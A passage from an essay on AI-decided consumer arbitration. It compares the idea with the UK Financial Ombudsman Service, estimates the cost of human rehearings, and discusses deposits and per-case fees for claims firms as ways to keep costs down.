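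The best solution is probably to treat the two sides differently, as the UK does for financial complaints. Financial firms there can't opt out of the ombudsman, while customers choose whether to use it and can reject its decision. An AI company could agree in advance to accept an AI decision on any claim below, say, $5,000, and let each customer choose whether to use the system after a dispute arises. The company would get cheap decisions and avoid most of the pressure from fees, but it could no longer refuse awkward cases. Few companies would accept that unless a law or a regulator required it.

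The cost of human review depends on how many people ask for it. Suppose an AI decision with a hearing costs $50 and a human rehearing costs $900. The average cost per case is $140 if one case in ten goes to a rehearing, $320 if three in ten do and $590 if six in ten do. The higher figures are plausible because every award has a loser and a free second chance is hard to turn down. Even $590 is about half of the $1,200 that four hours of an AAA arbitrator's time would cost, but it is far more than the $25 per decision that would make mass claims cheap.

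The UK ombudsman's cost per case rose from £1,029 to £1,175 in a year, partly because more people took their complaints to the second stage. A fee for rehearings would hold the cost down, but it would discourage poorer customers most. A better option might be a $50 deposit that the customer gets back if the human reviewer changes any part of the result, with a waiver for people who can't afford it. The company should pay for any rehearing it requests, so that it can't wear customers down by appealing every loss.

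The ombudsman also found a way to limit weak claims without charging people who bring their own. Since April 2025, claims firms and other professional representatives have had to pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*. Cases from professional representatives fell from 152,772 to 51,253. The share of complaints that people withdrew or abandoned fell from 35% to 18%, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. Some of the drop in cases came from a lull in complaints about car loans rather than from the charge. An AI-run system could copy the charge, but this would not stop a customer's own chatbot from filing false claims one at a time.
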